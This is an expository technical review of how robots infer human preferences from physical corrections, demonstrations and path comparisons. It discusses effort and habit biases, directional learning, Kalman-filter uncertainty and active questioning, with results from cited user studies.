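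Skalse and Abate (2024) bring these results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that researchers can make models of people more accurate but will probably never remove every error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Correcting one robot arm at one table may be narrow enough for a useful model, but the evidence on habit and co-contraction suggests that a single effort penalty leaves out a good deal even there.

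### When a demonstration is awkward

When a person guides a slack arm, a wrong effort penalty matters less than a wrong idea of what the person can physically do. Suppose the direct path from a shelf to a table is 80 centimetres long and passes over a laptop. The person can't reach past the robot's elbow, so they guide the arm along a path of 110 centimetres. If the robot assumes a penalty of one unit for every 10 centimetres of travel, it will infer that avoiding something on the direct path is worth about 3 units to the person, and the laptop is the obvious candidate. If the person repeats the demonstration from the same spot, they will probably make the same detour, and the robot will become surer that they want to avoid the laptop.

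Even a single demonstration may make the robot's error large relative to its uncertainty. If the robot samples the arm's position 20 times a second and treats each sample as a separate choice, five seconds of guiding give it 100 measurements. With the noise and bias from the first table, its estimate would be off by 5 posterior standard deviations.

Freedman and colleagues tested a related case in simulation. Their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although the path with the highest reward avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person therefore demonstrated a long path through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the safer path, and it learned a very inaccurate reward.

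The equipment also limits the paths people can demonstrate. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, point out that a joystick may move an arm in only two dimensions at a time, so people have to switch modes and demonstrate a path in separate segments. A robot that treated such a path as ideal would learn to move in segments. Their method instead uses demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed, so the robot can find a smoother path than the person could show it.

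*How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compared guiding a robot by hand with controlling it remotely. Robots trained on hand-guided demonstrations did best at opening a drawer and flipping a glass. But when the task was to press hard on a bottle of hand sanitizer, replaying the recorded positions of the robot's hand failed at the first attempt. Positions alone don't record how hard the robot has to press, so a robot could copy the person's path exactly and still not apply the force the task needs.

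## Learning methods that assume less about effort

A robot can avoid some of these errors by inferring less from each push. The basic update rule treats the size of a push as the strength of a preference, but effort, stiffness and habit also affect that size. Other methods use only the direction of a push, or only which of two paths the person preferred.

### Learning from direction alone

*Learning From Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that a correction points towards improvement. Let g be the direction of change in the robot's motion that raises the person's reward fastest. In the earlier examples with a reward of θ·u, g is θ. The method requires a push u to satisfy g·u > 0, so the push may point anywhere within 90 degrees of g.

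Methods that use the size of a push usually require the corrected motion to be better than the old one, a condition that becomes harder to meet as the robot improves. Suppose a push lowers the mug by 5 centimetres. If the mug was 20 centimetres too high, the push helps. If it was 2 centimetres too high, the push leaves it 3 centimetres too low, which is worse, even though the direction was right.

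The robot starts with a range of possible values for each weight, guesses a point near the middle and plans the best motion for that guess. If the guess were correct, no small push could improve the motion. A push that does improve it therefore defines a boundary through the guess, with the true weights on one side. The robot discards the other side, moves its guess to the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region, and plans again. With r weights, each push removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume.

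A wrong effort cost does not invalidate this reasoning. Let effort be λuᵀMu, where M is any positive definite matrix, meaning that every push takes some effort. The best push is u = M⁻¹g/(2λ), so

g·u = gᵀM⁻¹g/(2λ) > 0

because the inverse of a positive definite matrix is also positive definite. In the earlier example of unequal effort, a person who cared equally about height and distance pushed with (0.5, 0.125). If the directional method starts from a guess of zero, it infers only that 4θ₁ + θ₂ > 0, which is true of this person.

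The argument also covers effort costs that aren't quadratic. A person who chooses to push must expect a gain larger than the effort cost, so the gain is positive. If pushing further brings diminishing returns, g·u is at least as large as the gain and is therefore also positive. The argument still holds when people undershoot to save effort or exaggerate to teach the robot, as long as the direction of the push stays within the limit.

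There is a lot of room for error in direction. If the hardest direction takes four times as much effort as the easiest, effort can turn the best push away from g by at most 37 degrees. The largest average bias towards a repeated movement that Tsay and colleagues measured was 28 degrees. The two add up to 65 degrees, which is still within the limit. With a 16-fold difference in effort, the total could reach 90 degrees.

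Forces that the person didn't choose can still make the method fail. Suppose someone presses the mug down with 1 newton while their stiff arm drags it up with 1.5. The robot records an upward push and discards the part of the set of possible weights that contains the true ones. It can never recover them, because the set only shrinks. A habitual push in the wrong direction has the same effect, especially when the robot is nearly right and the deliberate part of the push is small. Jin and colleagues let the robot average several pushes before each cut, which reduces random noise but not habit or steady drag. They also warn that the method may fail if a person steers towards different acceptable motions at different times, for example by switching between two routes round a vase.

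Ignoring the size of a push also discards information. The robot can't learn from one push whether to lower the mug by 2 centimetres or 20. To narrow each of five weights to a tenth of its initial range, the robot has to reduce the volume of possible weights by a factor of 100,000. That takes 17 pushes if each removes half of the remaining volume, and up to 52 if each removes only the guaranteed fifth.

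In a user study, 17 people taught a simulated arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated drone to fly through a gate. They used both the directional method and a version of the basic update rule.

| Measure | Arm, direction only | Arm, basic rule | Drone, direction only | Drone, basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 97.65% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 | 3.27 | 12.20 |

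All four differences were significant. People needed few corrections because the robot could complete the task without learning the exact weights. But they gave the corrections by pressing keys, and the basic rule used how long they held a key down as the size of the correction, so the study provides no evidence about physical effort. The two methods also update the weights differently, so ignoring size may not explain the whole advantage. A person also taught a real drone to fly through a gate with three keyboard corrections.

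### Comparing one path with another

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score paths, without giving it a list of features. They bend the person's path smoothly in random ways to create nearby alternatives, then train the network so that the person's path scores higher:

P(person's path is better) = exp(R(person's path)) / (exp(R(person's path)) + exp(R(alternative)))

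R is the total score of a path. From each correction, the network also learns to score the corrected segment higher than the one the robot had planned, and no term represents effort.

Effort can still distort the result. If someone wants the mug 20 centimetres lower but stops after 16 to save effort, the corrected path is still better than the original, so comparing those two is sound. But the network also learns to score the corrected path above the random alternatives, including paths 18 centimetres lower that the person would prefer. A habitual sideways pull causes the same kind of error. Comparing a correction only with the path it replaced is therefore safer, though it leaves more uncertainty about which path is best.

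Mehta and Losey tested their method with 15 people, who taught a robot arm one of three tasks. Each method received six inputs. The arm's final path was closer to the ideal with their method than with two competing methods in all three tasks, and significantly better than with a third method in one task. The variety of inputs may explain part of the advantage, because people using their method gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, while two of the competing methods learned only from demonstrations. Learning a reward from scratch helped mainly when the robot was missing a relevant feature. In simulations where the robot knew every relevant feature, methods that used those features did as well or better.

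In the most recent work on comparisons, Wang and Fitzgerald score individual moments of a robot's behaviour. If one moment scores higher than another by d, their model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability Φ(d/0.1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a difference of 0.1, that probability is 84%. They tried several assumptions about what a correction reveals and tested how well each identified the person's goal and predicted when the person would step in.

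| What the method assumes | Error in inferred goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicted timing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path is better on average | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| Corrected path is better at every point | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Behaviour got steadily worse before the correction | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Behaviour improved, then got worse | 0.239 | 1.109 |

Comparing the paths point by point worked best for inferring goals, and assuming a steady decline worked best for timing. A method that combined the two did well at both, including for people whose corrections it had not trained on. These results are good evidence that a robot can learn from corrections without an effort penalty. But the training used the true goals, the methods were tested on recorded corrections rather than on a robot as it learned, and inferring where to put a block is simpler than inferring how to carry a mug.

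All these comparisons assume that the person had a reason to intervene. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons asked eight people to correct a robot arm that inserted a peg, poured from a cup, and drew and erased a square. The participants had seen the correct motion beforehand, but they spent about as long correcting error-free motions as faulty ones, and sometimes pushed harder on error-free motions than on motions that would have failed. The researchers suggest that participants had come to expect errors, which is plausible because at least three-quarters of the trials contained one. A robot that compares paths would learn from such a push that a good motion was bad, and under the basic update rule, a harder push would increase its confidence in that mistake.

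Pang and colleagues use the corrected path as an example to follow and the original path as an example to avoid. In a task where the robot had to keep a cup upright, one demonstration and four corrections used this way reduced the error in the cup's angle by nearly 50% compared with demonstrations alone. However, the force of the push still determines how far the path bends, so the method remains vulnerable to stiffness and exaggeration. It also ignores forces below 4.5 newtons. This threshold would exclude the 1 to 2 newtons that people typically exerted when trying not to push, but it would also exclude gentle deliberate corrections.

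### Reading several corrections together

A person sometimes has to make the robot's path worse before improving it, as in the earlier task with the grocery bag. Suppose pushing either arm 1 unit towards the goal gains 1 point, but each unit of stretch or squeeze loses 2. Pushing the first arm loses 1 point overall. Pushing the second arm then gains 3, because it also restores the bag's shape. The two pushes together gain 2 points, but the first breaks the assumption behind directional learning and makes the corrected path worse than the old one.

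Li and colleagues handle this by scoring the whole sequence, as described earlier. They also had fifteen people try the method in a browser, steering simulated robots away from a danger zone. With one robot, using only the final path worked about as well as scoring the sequence. When two robots had to stay in formation, the accuracy of the final-path method dropped sharply, and the sequence method did better.

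The sequence method still penalizes squared effort, so a wrong penalty can bias it. Removing the penalty doesn't work in the one-dimensional example, because the best push would then be infinitely hard, leaving the robot nothing to compare the actual push with. Scoring pushes together doesn't remove the effect of a habit, since the habit is present in every push. The method is most useful when people need several pushes to make one change and the robot has only a few clearly different rewards to choose between.

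### Keeping uncertainty over the weights

A robot can also keep track of how unsure it is. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace the fixed learning rate α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements:

θ̂(new) = θ̂(old) + K(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

K is large when the robot's estimate of the weights is uncertain and small when corrections are noisy. For example, if there is one weight with an initial variance of 1, and the measurement noise also has a variance of 1, the first correction moves the estimate halfway to the value that correction implies, the second moves it a third of the way, and the third moves it a quarter of the way.

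The robot can use its uncertainty to choose where to learn. For example, it may start near the laptop because corrections made far from the laptop provide no information about it. When no one is there to correct it, the robot can plan cautiously. If its estimated weight on crossing a table is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it also considers −0.3, one standard deviation lower, and may avoid the table.

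The filter handles noise well but not bias. It assumes that errors average out to zero. After each correction, its uncertainty falls by an amount that depends on the situation but not on what the person does, so it falls as much after contradictory pushes as after consistent ones. Losey and O'Malley tested the filter with simulated people who moved only the worst point of the robot's path, and it learned faster than the basic rule. They call these corrections biased, but each one moved that point towards the right path, so the test didn't cover habits that pull the robot away from it.

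The filter does limit overconfidence in one way, by allowing for the person's preferences to drift between corrections. If the drift adds a variance of 0.1 each time, the standard deviation in the example never falls below 0.52, so a constant bias of 0.5 stays within one standard deviation instead of growing to five. However, the estimate never settles, because each new correction moves it 27% of the way towards what the correction implies. The filter also can't represent uncertainty about a feature it lacks. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that such methods still assume that the robot can represent what the person wants.

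### Measuring or learning how each person pushes

A designer could measure effort instead of making fewer assumptions about it. If a person pushes towards a known goal, the designer knows g and can use the person's pushes to solve 2λMu = g for M. In the mug example with λ = 1, someone told to lower the mug pushes with (0.5, 0), and someone told to move it away pushes with (0, 0.125). Together, these pushes give M = diag(1, 4). The designer could also ask the person to follow the robot without correcting it, as Edraki and colleagues did, and subtract the force they still apply from their later corrections.

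This would correct for stable differences between people and directions, but it takes time. M contains 6 separate numbers for three directions and 28 for seven joints, and it changes with posture. Five pushes in each of three directions and four postures make 60 pushes, which take 15 minutes at 15 seconds each. People also relax as they learn what the robot will do, so the measurements may soon be out of date. They may also push differently when following instructions than when they want something, as may have happened in the first robot studies.

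A less demanding option is to learn a model of people from many users with known goals. Hong and colleagues found that models closer to real human behaviour led to better inferred rewards in Lunar Lander. The goals must be known because behaviour alone can't determine both a person's reward and their biases. But more detailed models don't always transfer to new people. Wang and Fitzgerald also tested a model that separately represented what the person wanted and what they expected the robot to do. It was significantly worse at inferring goals for people it had not trained on, while the simpler models they compared it with showed no significant loss. They had adapted this model from another method, so the original might do better.

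A flexible model can also explain away a real preference. Suppose someone consistently pulls the mug towards themselves, and the robot allows for both a preference p and a habit h. If it initially considers zero the most likely value of each, with variances σₚ² and σₕ², then after many pushes it attributes to preference a share of

σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₕ²)

If habits and preferences have equal variances, the robot attributes half of the correction to preference. If it expects habits to vary three times as widely as preferences, it attributes only 10% to preference. More pulls from the same position don't change this, so a person who wants the mug closer could keep pulling while the robot treats each pull as further evidence of habit. A correction from the other side of the table, or a question to the person, would help the robot separate the two.

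### Asking the person

Mehta and Losey let the robot show a person two paths and ask which is better. Comparing paths requires no pushing, so someone who can't reach across the table can still say that the mug should go there. Mehta and Losey suggest using differences between kinds of input to find out which kinds are biased, but leave this to future work.

The robot trains three networks to score paths, then asks a person to compare two paths for which each network predicts a clear winner but the networks disagree on which. If two networks give the first path a 100% chance of being better and the third gives the second path a 100% chance, the person's answer provides 0.92 bits of information. It provides none if all three give the same path a 100% chance or all rate the paths equally good. In simulations with 500 people, the robot learned more from ten questions chosen this way than from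 ten random ones.

A robot that asks only when its three networks disagree may not discover a habit. All three learn from the same pushes, so they may all predict with high confidence that the person wants the mug close. A designer could add a network that treats the pull as habit, and its disagreement with the others would prompt a question. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, one answer changes even odds to 9 to 1.

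Questions take up the person's time. Showing two eight-second paths takes at least 16 seconds, longer than many corrections. The usefulness of questions also depends on what the robot can represent. When a feature was missing in the simulations, a method that relied on known features got worse as people answered more questions, because it attributed their answers to the features it had.

### What recent systems use in practice

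Recent systems that don't infer a reward need no model of effort. But the add-on network in Compliant Residual DAgger can still copy people's habits and unintended contact forces along with their skill. TATIC only has to recognize a command such as "slow" or "stop", and doesn't have to estimate how much the person cares.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* relies less on the details of human corrections. It uses them only to determine the directions in which the robot may adjust its motion and the typical size of those adjustments. The robot's practice data does not include the recorded corrections. A person's habitual pull on the robot may add a useless direction to the search, but the robot can learn from the task reward not to use it.

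Effort could still limit what the robot discovers. If people's outward corrections are only a quarter as large as their downward ones because pushing outward is harder, the robot will explore only about a quarter as far outward as downward. The robot also needs a task reward that it can measure. If it earns that reward whenever the mug reaches the table, practice alone won't teach it to carry the mug low.
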